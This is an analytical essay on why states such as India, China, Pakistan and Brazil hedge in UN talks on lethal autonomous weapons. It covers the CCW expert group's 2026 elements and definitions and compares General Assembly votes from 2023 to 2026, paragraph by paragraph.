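# Why major non-Western states hedge in UN talks on autonomous weapons

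## How the UN talks work and what counts as hedging

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN papers abbreviate lethal autonomous weapon systems as LAWS. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, at first only in Geneva under a treaty on conventional arms. Since 2023 they have also discussed them in the General Assembly in New York. No treaty deals with these weapons by name, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Governments disagree about whether that general law is enough.

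Some states ask for a treaty, and a few refuse one outright. Others hedge by supporting limits in principle while keeping, in the details of their positions, the freedom to build the weapons, use them, or refuse the rules later. India, China, Pakistan, Brazil and the African states are easily accused of hedging, but whether any one of them does depends on what it has said, in which forum, and about which weapons.

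### The weapon and its disputed boundary

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the late 1980s, is a loitering munition: a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. People choose the area, and before launch the crew loads the kinds of radar signal the aircraft should look for. When its sensor picks up a matching signal, it dives at the source and explodes. The aircraft selects that particular radar without anyone approving the attack, and at launch nobody may have known the radar was there.

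Other loitering munitions look much like the Harpy from outside but send video to an operator, who picks the target and orders the strike. The only difference can be the software. The Harpy also shares some features with guns that warships have carried for decades, which in automatic mode detect and fire on incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. A definition broad enough to include the Harpy may include those guns too, and the navies that rely on them don't want them covered by a treaty. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous at all. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the same lack of agreement on definitions behind the US military's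 push to put AI into its weapons.

In September 2026 the expert group that drafts for the Geneva talks agreed on its own wording for what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it from paragraph 25 of the group's report, which describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and without intervention by a human operator. On the closing day the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood this wording. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not the purpose of its design or its primary function, and that the group had considered proposals based on those criteria and not adopted them. On that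 reading, an autonomous weapon built to destroy radar equipment would count if its strike can kill the radar's crew.

In den Bosch also distinguished between attacks whose planners have picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, and attacks whose planners have named only a category. If the machine decides which objects within a category to strike, as the Harpy does, the weapon stays inside the characterization.

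This definition looks broad, but some of its wording is disputed. Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text has components "operating together". EJIL: Talk! illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. Under the new wording, a sensor or data processor in a network might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply data to one, and states might then have to review its legality as they would review a new weapon. In den Bosch answered that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids a term that delegations understood differently. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that several observers also objected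 when the chair put the verb "identify" back into the draft in January, because they worried that it would narrow the scope. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to meet the definition, a government could argue that a weapon whose targets a human had identified beforehand falls outside it.

Disputes over definitions matter because a state that endorses a ban on autonomous weapons may give up very little if it also gets to define them.

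### Geneva, where one objection is enough

The older forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, such as those on mines and booby traps or on lasers designed to blind, and each state chooses which protocols to join. A rule on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. Diplomats call this kind of agreement a "binding instrument", meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it.

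The parties decide by consensus, which in CCW practice means that a decision passes only if no party objects. This rule applies at every stage. The parties first give a mandate to the expert group, officially the Group of Governmental Experts, at their annual meeting or at the review conference they hold about every five years. The group is open to every party, and government delegations, not independent specialists, make its decisions. The group debates a draft and adopts a report, which goes to the review conference. The conference then decides whether the work continues and for what purpose. A state that dislikes the direction of the talks therefore has several chances to block them, but it rarely needs to, because the other delegations draft with its objection in mind.

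In the last week of drafting, for example, in den Bosch removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacture, among other things. He told delegations on 3 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some would not accept the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while the softer "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He took the paragraph out because no other verb was available. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal and carried on.

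The process is also rather fragile. In September 2025, three of the groups that the parties divide into reported that they could not find anyone to chair that year's annual meeting. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states formed in the Cold War, then nominated the Ugandan diplomat Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the nomination came with an understanding that the meeting would last one day, make only administrative and procedural decisions, and hold no general debate.

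Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the CCW's fifth review conference set up the expert group. The group first met in 2017. In 2019 it agreed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more demanding task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because this wording allowed for either a protocol or a political declaration, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that would never sign one could both agree to draft the elements.

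From 2024 the group worked on a document that in den Bosch called the rolling text. In a speech published as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he described it as his "best guess" at what elements of a future instrument might look like, to be revised at every formal session. The drafting took thirty days of formal meetings over three years, plus many informal ones. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, still opened with a warning that there was no consensus on any part until there was consensus on the whole. The group adopted its final report on the evening of 4 September 2026, after the chair had stopped the clock and sent delegates to another room to finish.

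### New York, where the majority decides

In the General Assembly, one state cannot block a resolution by objecting, because decisions are made by vote. The First Committee, which includes every UN member, handles disarmament. One or more governments submit a draft resolution, others sign up as sponsors, and the committee votes. It recommends the drafts it approves to the full Assembly, which votes again. The resulting resolution is a recommendation and creates no legal duty, even for the states that voted for it.

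A resolution begins with a preamble, which sets out what the Assembly recalls, recognises or reaffirms. The numbered operative paragraphs that follow contain the Assembly's requests. A delegation may request a separate vote on a single paragraph, so a government can vote against that paragraph or abstain on it and still vote for the resolution as a whole.

The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the third in a yearly series that large majorities have adopted, shows why a government might support a resolution without voting for every paragraph. In the preamble, the UN General Assembly reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and acknowledges that new technologies could in some circumstances help protect civilians. Hardly any state would object to either point. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty,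 quotes the operative part, in which the Assembly calls on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". A state that does not want negotiations has a reason to withhold its vote from that paragraph.

However, the Assembly left the negotiations with the CCW and urged it to proceed. The Assembly can act by majority, while a single state can block agreement in the CCW. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. By March of that year, in den Bosch was already saying that states would realistically miss the deadline, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

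### What states agreed in September 2026

Days after the adoption, in den Bosch presented the elements to the committee preparing the review conference. He described five parts, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The first characterizes the weapons. The second affirms that international humanitarian law applies and includes related prohibitions and regulations. The third requires control and human judgement, with some detail on how people are to exercise them. The fourth is a long set of measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The fifth covers responsibility and accountability.

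The structure follows what negotiators call the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Switzerland described it to the group as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". At the same meeting, the United States said the draft handled this well enough and criticized only how it stated existing law. The main dispute is now over which weapons and uses to prohibit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) singled out a clause in the July draft that prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to the ICRC, this clause puts into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Governments therefore give up little by accepting it, whereas a ban on weapons that target people, which some participants in the January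 consultations asked for, would have required some of them to give up much more.

Human control has a similar history. Campaigners and many governments have long asked for "meaningful human control", a standard for how much human judgement must remain over the use of force. States have never agreed on how much is meaningful. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that without such control there can be no meaningful responsibility for what a weapon does. By then, the rolling text had changed to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the required amount vary with the situation. The adopted elements use "control and human judgment". Russia accepts human control as a principle and holds that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Türkiye, a NATO member, stated for the record that the words create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require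 constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Opinions differ on how much the agreement is worth. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result fell well below its expectations, but it still wanted the elements to serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch took a similar position in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the same text, but declared that nothing the group had done should lead to a binding instrument or become the foundation for one. The drafters had deliberately worded the text to allow both interpretations. The November 2026 review conference endorsed no mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

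### Hedging, and how to recognise it

The term "hedging" comes from finance, where a hedge is a second bet that limits the loss on the first. Scholars of international relations adopted it mainly to describe how smaller Asian states deal with China and the United States. Evelyn Goh, writing on Southeast Asia in 2005, used it for what governments do when they cannot decide on a simpler course, such as siding with a great power, opposing it or staying neutral. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, in a 2008 article on Malaysia and Singapore, defined it as pursuing several policies whose effects offset one another when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper objected in 2015 that the usual definitions include too much ordinary state behaviour. Their objection has merit, since nearly every government keeps some options open.

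In arms talks, hedging means supporting limits in principle while keeping the freedom to build, use or refuse. A state must do both to count as hedging. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition on these weapons, which is an open refusal rather than hedging.

Nobody can observe a government's intentions, so the test for hedging has to rely on what it does in public. One sign is that the state supports a ban but defines the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban covers nothing it owns or plans to build. This can be checked by asking whether the ban would cover a real weapon, such as the Harpy. A second sign is that the state votes for a resolution as a whole but abstains on, or opposes, the operative paragraph that would lead to further action. The third is that the state insists that only the CCW may deal with the matter,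 knowing that any party there, itself included, can block the result.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A narrow definition may reflect an honest view that defensive guns on ships are not the problem. A split vote may follow from a legal objection, because states belong to different treaties and a paragraph that restates one state's obligations can impose new ones on another. On its own, the choice of forum is the weakest evidence of the three. The United Kingdom also calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work, and Austria, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, asked for a negotiating mandate there. Unlike Austria, Russia calls discussion anywhere else counterproductive and wants no new rules from the CCW either. A preference for the CCW begins to look like a hedge when the state that holds it also resists every step towards a result there.

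Some conduct should count against calling a state a hedger, most clearly sponsoring a text that calls for a treaty. Voting for every operative paragraph should also count, as should accepting a definition that covers weapons in the state's own arsenal or being willing to negotiate where it would have no veto. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a joint statement that Brazil read out for 42 countries in September 2025, which called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument". By November, the statement's supporters included Pakistan, Nigeria, France and Germany, but not India or China. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August 2026 over 70 states were ready to negotiate on that text, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

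A signature on that statement is evidence against hedging, but it is weaker than it looks because the statement asks for "an instrument", which need not be binding, and for negotiations within the CCW. The CCW runs on consensus, so a government can safely call for negotiations there if it expects another government to block them. Sponsoring a call for a treaty in the General Assembly is stronger evidence against hedging, because no single objection can stop the text from passing there.

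## How these states voted in the General Assembly, 2023 to 2026

Every autumn since 2023, the General Assembly's First Committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by a wide margin. Pakistan and Brazil voted for the first three, and Brazil was also a sponsor from 2024. China abstained on all three. India voted against the first, abstained on the second and voted for the third. Three African states, Mali, Niger and Burundi, opposed or abstained on a resolution in the committee votes. Madagascar and South Sudan abstained when the full Assembly voted in December 2023.

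| Year and resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | India | China | Pakistan | Brazil | African states that opposed or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against (committee) | Abstained (committee) | Yes | Yes | Mali and Niger against (committee); Madagascar and South Sudan abstained (full Assembly) |
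| 2024 (79/62) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Yes, sponsor | None |
| 2025 (80/57) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Yes, sponsor | Burundi abstained in committee, then voted against |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia cast the five votes against the text in committee in 2023, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The full Assembly adopted it that December with 152 votes in favour, a figure given in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The UN library's entry for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that 51 of the 54 African members voted yes in 2024, including Mali, Niger and Burundi. Benin, São Tomé and Príncipe, and South Sudan did not vote.

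The number of yes votes depends a lot on how many states vote. Yes votes in committee fell from 161 in 2024 to 156 in 2025, but the number of states voting also fell, from 177 to 169, so the share in favour rose slightly, from 91 to 92 per cent. A state's absence does not mean that it opposes a resolution. Cabo Verde, for example, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution but does not appear among the states that voted on it in committee.

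The committee approved the fourth resolution in October 2026 with the support of 163 states, seven more than the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total alone doesn't show whether India voted yes again or China abstained again. In the three earlier years, the full Assembly held its own vote in December.

### What the Assembly asked for each year

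The Assembly asked for something different each year, so a government that changed its vote may have been responding to the new text rather than changing its policy. In 2023 the Assembly put the subject on the next year's agenda and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views. In *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), Stop Killer Robots welcomed this as a first step but regretted that the Assembly had not called for negotiations.

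The 2024 resolution went further by setting up two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member and not only to the CCW's parties. Russia voted against the resolution, and its Foreign Ministry argued that the sponsors' real aim was to open a parallel discussion in New York and undermine the expert group in Geneva. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had the opposite complaint, writing in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a small number of heavily armed states had forced the sponsors to cut the text back.

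The consultations took place in May 2025, and 96 states attended. That autumn the sponsors asked for less in New York than they had in 2024, and did not request another round. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) explains that the new text only encouraged governments to "conduct further exchanges", without saying where or in what form. The sponsors asked for more in Geneva than they had the year before, adding a call for the CCW's parties to finish their elements with a view to negotiations.

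That trade may have made the 2025 text easier for India to support, since India wants the subject kept in the CCW. But it doesn't explain why India voted against the 2023 text, which asked for little more than a report, and then only abstained in 2024, when the Assembly created a discussion in New York. If India had been reacting to the wording alone, its 2024 vote should have been harsher than its 2023 vote.

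### The 2025 resolution, paragraph by paragraph

The 2025 vote is the most useful to examine closely because the First Committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs before voting on the whole text. The United States, Iran and Russia requested these separate votes, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the committee. The United Nations published how each state voted on each paragraph and on the whole text.

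Brazil and Pakistan voted for all eleven paragraphs. India voted for eight and abstained on three.

One of India's abstentions was on operative paragraph 3, which asks for the elements to be completed "with a view to future negotiations". The CCW's parties had already told the expert group to complete the elements, and India had joined the consensus on that mandate. India therefore probably abstained because of the reference to future negotiations, although the vote alone can't prove this.

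India also abstained on operative paragraph 1. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* summarises this paragraph as calling for a comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach and encouraging states to hold further exchanges. No state voted against it, and of the ten that abstained, only India went on to vote for the resolution.

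India's third abstention was on the second paragraph of the preamble, which begins by affirming international law, including the UN Charter. This is surprising because India had agreed in Geneva in 2019 that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. The previous year's resolution may help explain the abstention. According to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, that resolution's affirmation also covered human rights law and international criminal law. A government can accept international humanitarian law as the standard and still not want these other bodies of law written into a text on weapons. Here too, India was the only state to abstain on the paragraph and then support the resolution as a whole.

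Although India had supported neither the 2023 nor the 2024 Assembly resolution, it voted for the opening paragraph of the preamble, which recalls both.

China abstained on all eleven paragraphs and on the resolution as a whole. Five of the paragraphs drew no votes against, so China withheld support even from wording that Russia and the United States did not oppose. On the same day that the full Assembly adopted the autonomous weapons text, it adopted another on artificial intelligence in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. China neither opposed that text nor abstained on it, so its abstentions on autonomous weapons did not reflect a general reluctance to vote for resolutions on military AI. It seems to object to this particular series of resolutions, or to what they say about autonomous weapons.

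The paragraph votes show little about African states' positions. Forty-five African states voted for the whole resolution in committee, but ten of them did not vote on paragraph 3: Benin, Burkina Faso, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, Guinea-Bissau, Kenya, Mali, Niger, Rwanda and Uganda. The other 35 voted for the paragraph, and no African state voted against it or abstained. Small delegations often have trouble covering long voting sessions, so the ten absences are weak evidence of doubt. But they leave Mali and Niger, which moved from no to yes on the resolution, with no recorded position on its most contested operative paragraph.

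These absences also account for most of the drop in support between the whole text, with 156 votes in favour, and paragraph 3, with 135. Only eight of the states that voted for the resolution abstained on that paragraph. Fifteen others did not vote on it. (Two states, Poland and Nicaragua, voted for the paragraph but not for the resolution, which is why the difference is 21 and not 23.)

### Which states changed their votes

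Of the five cases, India moved furthest in one direction over the three years, and it did so gradually. Mali and Niger voted yes in 2024, a year before India, on a text that Russia attacked for opening a second track in New York. Both had voted with Russia in committee in 2023, but whatever their reasons, they were no longer following its position on this subject.

Burundi moved in the opposite direction, voting yes in 2024, abstaining in committee in November 2025, and voting no in the full Assembly on 1 December. That day it also voted against the resolution on military AI and against one on keeping human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Because Burundi opposed three AI resolutions at one meeting, its vote on autonomous weapons probably did not reflect a judgement about those weapons in particular.

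The United States changed its position more sharply than any other large power. It voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one. In committee, the other votes against the 2025 resolution came from Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United States still voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs, including the one on further exchanges that India would not support, and opposed four, including paragraph 3.

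The United States also turned against the resolution on military AI in the same year, so the reference to future negotiations does not seem to explain the American change on its own. In its explanation of that vote, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". This objection is much broader than one about a clause on autonomous weapons.

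Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 and voted against in 2025. North Korea abstained in committee in 2023 and has voted against since. Argentina voted yes in 2024, but in 2025 it abstained on the resolution and opposed paragraph 3.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania neither opposed the text nor abstained in the 2023 committee vote, but all five abstained in the full Assembly in 2024, as did Ukraine, India and China. In 2025 the three Baltic states and Romania voted yes, while Poland abstained again. These European states are all either close to the war in Ukraine or fighting in it. Human Rights Watch (2024) observed that many of the states that opposed the text or abstained in 2024 had been investing heavily in military AI and in autonomous weapons for land, sea and air.

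The list of sponsors also changed over this period. In 2023 there were 43, including 15 EU members, among them Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. By 2025 only four EU members remained: Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta. The eleven that dropped off still voted yes. Brazil became a sponsor in 2024 and stayed, and Cuba and Colombia joined in 2025. Each year there were two African sponsors, Sierra Leone and either Cabo Verde or Malawi. Sponsorship may depend partly on how widely the drafters look for partners, so the European decline need not mean a change of policy. Still, by 2025 countries such as Brazil were doing more in public to support the resolution than Germany was.

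### Is the pattern non-Western?

The 2025 committee votes don't support the idea that hedging is a habit of non-Western governments. If it were, Western states and their close allies should have voted differently from India and China.

| State | Operative paragraph 1 (further exchanges) | Operative paragraph 3 ("future negotiations") | Whole text | All eleven paragraphs (for–against–abstaining) |
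|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11–0–0 |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11–0–0 |
| Japan | Yes | Abstained | Yes | 9–0–2 |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | 8–0–3 |
| Poland | Yes | Yes | Abstained | 7–0–4 |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | 0–0–11 |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | 0–0–11 |
| United States | Yes | Against | Against | 7–4–0 |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Against | 1–2–8 |
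| Russia | Abstained | Against | Against | 0–5–6 |

Eight states supported the resolution but abstained on paragraph 3, a split vote that can signal hedging. They were India, Nepal, Paraguay and five military allies of the United States: Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. Lithuania abstained on four paragraphs in total and India on three. If this vote is enough to classify India as a hedger, Japan must be classified the same way.

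Japan and South Korea supported the paragraphs on further exchanges and on international law, while India supported neither. But India voted for the tenth paragraph of the preamble, which the United States, Israel and Russia opposed and on which Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained. India was therefore more cautious than Japan and South Korea about where the discussion takes place and which law it covers, but not on every issue.

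China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and NATO member Türkiye all abstained on every paragraph and on the resolution as a whole. These four governments have very different alliances, so it would be hard to infer a shared motive from their identical records. More unusually, Poland supported paragraph 3, including its reference to future negotiations, but withheld its vote on the resolution as a whole.

Russia has voted against every year, and by 2025 the United States and Israel had joined it, so the outright opponents aren't a non-Western group either. These three are openly opposed rather than hedging. Non-Western states are divided, as Brazil and Pakistan gave full support but India and China did not. Western states are also divided, as Germany and the United Kingdom voted for every paragraph but the United States did not.

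Resistance also shrank between 2024 and 2025, at least as measured by the vote on the least popular operative paragraph. In the 2024 committee, that paragraph passed by 131 votes to 4 with 20 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. In 2025 the least popular was paragraph 3, which passed in committee by 135 to 5 with 13 abstentions and then in the full Assembly by 138 to 5 with 14 abstentions.

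### What a vote on a non-binding text can show

A government gives up very little by voting for a non-binding resolution. The United States, for example, could vote for two resolutions that did not call for negotiations, and then vote against the third, without breaking any commitment.

Other counts of support are much lower than the Assembly's totals. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots had counted about 70 states as ready to negotiate. In November, states agreed to further talks aimed at regulation by 2028, with the backing of around 100 of them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. These figures are not fully comparable with the 163 yes votes in the First Committee, because 67 UN members are not parties to the CCW. Those 67 states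 could account for the whole gap between 100 and 163, so the totals don't show how many governments voted for the resolution without wanting binding rules.

A vote against or an abstention is also ambiguous, because a government may object to the forum rather than to the idea of limits. Telling the two apart requires reading the government's explanation of its vote. Russia's explanation in 2024 was about the forum, though its statements in Geneva make clear that it also opposes new rules. Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt explained their positions on the 2024 resolution too, although all three voted for it.

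Votes are, I think, better evidence of reluctance than of commitment.

India's abstention on paragraph 3 says more about its position than its vote for the whole resolution does, because a government that can't accept a non-binding phrase about future negotiations is unlikely to accept a mandate to start them. A government that accepts the phrase may still refuse the mandate, so Pakistan's eleven yes votes are consistent with wanting a treaty but also with expecting others to prevent one. Brazil's support is harder to dismiss. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists it among the 21 states that submitted the draft, which already included the phrase about future negotiations.

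## India: rules by consensus that leave room for defence

India's position falls between that of Russia, which rejects new rules on autonomous weapons, and that of Brazil and Pakistan, which ask for a treaty. Indian diplomats argue that the CCW is the right forum and that a parallel track in New York would split the work. They also argue that existing law applies to these weapons and that any outcome must balance military necessity with humanitarian concerns.

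A government could favour keeping the talks in the CCW and still want a binding protocol soon, because the CCW can produce one. According to the United Nations transcript, South Africa told the CCW's preparatory committee in September 2026 that spreading the talks over several forums would deepen divisions, and in the same statement it asked for a clear negotiating mandate. India also argues for keeping the talks in the CCW but does not ask for such a mandate.

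### India in the chair, 2017 and 2018

The Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the expert group in its first two years. The group's 2018 report listed ten possible guiding principles, and in 2019, under a new chair, the group added an eleventh on how people and machines interact. The principles can't count as Indian policy, because Gill was chairing the group and not speaking for India, and the other delegations had to accept every line. India still takes some credit for them. NDTV reported that India's ambassador Charanjeet Singh pointed to the country's contribution at a UN meeting in June 2026.

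Two of the principles are very close to what India has argued since. Under one, the CCW is an appropriate framework because it seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Under the other, policy measures should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology, or access to them. Indian diplomats had raised the issue of access before India took the chair, saying in the informal meetings before the expert group that new controls should not widen the technology gap between states.

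The principles also give India an answer to those who want a treaty. In February 2026, India told the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating forum in Geneva, that the principles, though not binding, already express "a clear and significant normative understanding" that humanitarian law fully covers autonomous weapons (India, 2026). If the norm exists, governments only have to spell it out, and they can do that for years without deciding whether the result will be a treaty.

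Indian diplomats have called a binding instrument premature. The usual argument is that governments don't agree on what the weapons are, and that the technology is changing too fast to write lasting rules. The expert group weakened the first point in September 2026 by agreeing on a characterization of the weapons. India welcomed the agreement as an important accomplishment and did not use the word "premature" in either of its statements to the preparatory committee.

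India did keep the second half, telling the committee that the technologies were still evolving rapidly and that any response should be able to keep pace. Austria and Mexico cited the same rapid change as a reason to hurry. I think their argument is stronger, because states can revise a protocol after adopting it. The CCW's parties amended their protocol on mines in 1996, and India praises the amended version as a model of balance.

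### From no to yes in the General Assembly

India voted against the 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, abstained on the 2024 one and voted for the 2025 one. Its objection to a parallel track can't explain the switch to abstaining, since the 2024 resolution did more to create such a track. India may have disliked voting with Russia and Belarus, but that is a guess.

The evidence is better for 2025, when India acknowledged the co-sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns" in its explanation of vote (India, 2025). India did not name the concerns or say that the sponsors had met all of them. The sponsors' most likely concession was to leave out a second round of consultations in New York. India still abstained on the paragraph that encouraged further exchanges, apparently because even this was more than it wanted to endorse.

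India also said that it "continues to believe" in the CCW as the appropriate forum, which suggests that this was not a new policy. It then restated the expert group's mandate, stressing that the group works by consensus and does not prejudge the nature of the instrument. India did not explain why it abstained on operative paragraph 3, but its emphasis on these points supports the reading that it objected to the reference to future negotiations.

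India explained only one of its abstentions, on the second paragraph of the preamble, saying that the application of human rights law "does not fall under the subject matter of this Committee". India was objecting to the UN body in which human rights law would be discussed, and did not claim that such law has no bearing on weapons.

India made a similar complaint elsewhere in the document. It abstained on a paragraph in the Arms Trade Treaty resolution that quoted the Pact for the Future, a declaration the Assembly adopted in 2024, because the quoted passage dealt with matters outside the committee's remit. The objection to human rights language therefore looks like a habit of Indian diplomacy in this committee, too general to support a theory about autonomous weapons.

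Still, the objection matters in practice because human rights law also governs police and border forces outside armed conflict. Leaving that law out of the text would keep the discussion closer to war, which is the CCW's subject, and further from what a government may do with autonomous weapons at home.

India seems to have moved from abstention to a yes vote because of the text's wording. If it had come to favour a treaty, it would have had little reason to withhold support from a non-binding phrase about negotiations. Its earlier move from no to abstention must have had some other cause, perhaps a decision that open opposition was doing India more harm than good. India's view of the right forum did not change on either occasion, and ten months after the yes vote it was still asking for more deliberation.

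### More time to deliberate

India spoke twice when the CCW's preparatory committee met in September 2026, days after the expert group adopted its elements. It welcomed the elements and their two-tier structure on 7 September, according to the United Nations transcript, and the next day called them a strong and carefully balanced foundation. India named no gaps, but several other governments listed what the drafters had taken out. Brazil, Mexico and Cuba, for instance, regretted the removal of language on how predictable the weapons must be and on whether investigators can trace what a weapon did.

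India did accept a characterization that covers the Harpy, a weapon it has bought. This counts against calling India a hedger, since a state that wanted a ban with no practical effect would have held out for a narrower definition. But the concession commits India to little, because the characterization is only a working one. According to the United Nations record of the expert group's last day, Türkiye pointed out before the adoption that the paragraph is without prejudice to future understandings. India can therefore reopen the matter when a ban is at stake.

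In September, India wanted the group's next mandate to allow "sufficient time" to "continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner". Austria had already told the committee that another mandate to deliberate would not settle anything the group had left open in its last week. Brazil said merely continuing the existing mandate would be unacceptable. India was closer to the United States, which asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions.

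India and the United States also made similar proposals about national practice. India suggested that governments use the forum to discuss how they apply the elements and guiding principles at home and compare best practices. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their legal obligations. Such exchanges could be useful because outsiders know little about how armies review and test these weapons. They would also let a government show progress without accepting any new duty, since each would choose what to report.

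On both days India said that states live with different "security realities" and that discussions on an instrument should look for common ground. It presumably had its rivalries with Pakistan and China in mind. India was politely saying that a rule that does no harm to Austria's security might do great harm to its own. That may well be true, but India did not say which rule it meant. Without an example, other delegations can't tell whether a particular exception would satisfy India or whether it would reject any binding text.

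India also asked the committee to avoid "parallel mandates" and parallel sets of rules. In March, the expert group's chair had warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere if the CCW failed to agree, according to ThePrint. Such a treaty would bind India only if India joined it, but others could still use it as a standard for judging Indian weapons, and India would have had no veto over the wording.

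The review conference in November gave India part of what it had asked for. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". He did not name them in that account, so it is unclear whether India was one of them.

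The work stays in the CCW under the consensus rule, and the parties left open whether the result will be legally binding, all of which suits India. The two-year limit suits it less, as does the task of elaborating an instrument, which is firmer than continuing to deliberate. India, like any other party, could have blocked the decision but let it pass. This counts only modestly in its favour, because it can still refuse the finished text.

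### Declarations on military AI

India also objects to parallel tracks on military AI in general. Since 2023 a group of governments led by the Netherlands and South Korea has held summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, which produce declarations that states can choose whether to sign. DICS's *Military AI Governance*, published by an Indian exam-preparation site, reports that India did not sign the 2026 declaration and connects the refusal with India's view that the CCW is the only proper forum for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

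That can be only part of the explanation, because the CCW could not take over most of what the REAIM summits discuss. Armies also use AI for logistics, intelligence and planning, and the expert group covers these uses only when they form part of a weapon.

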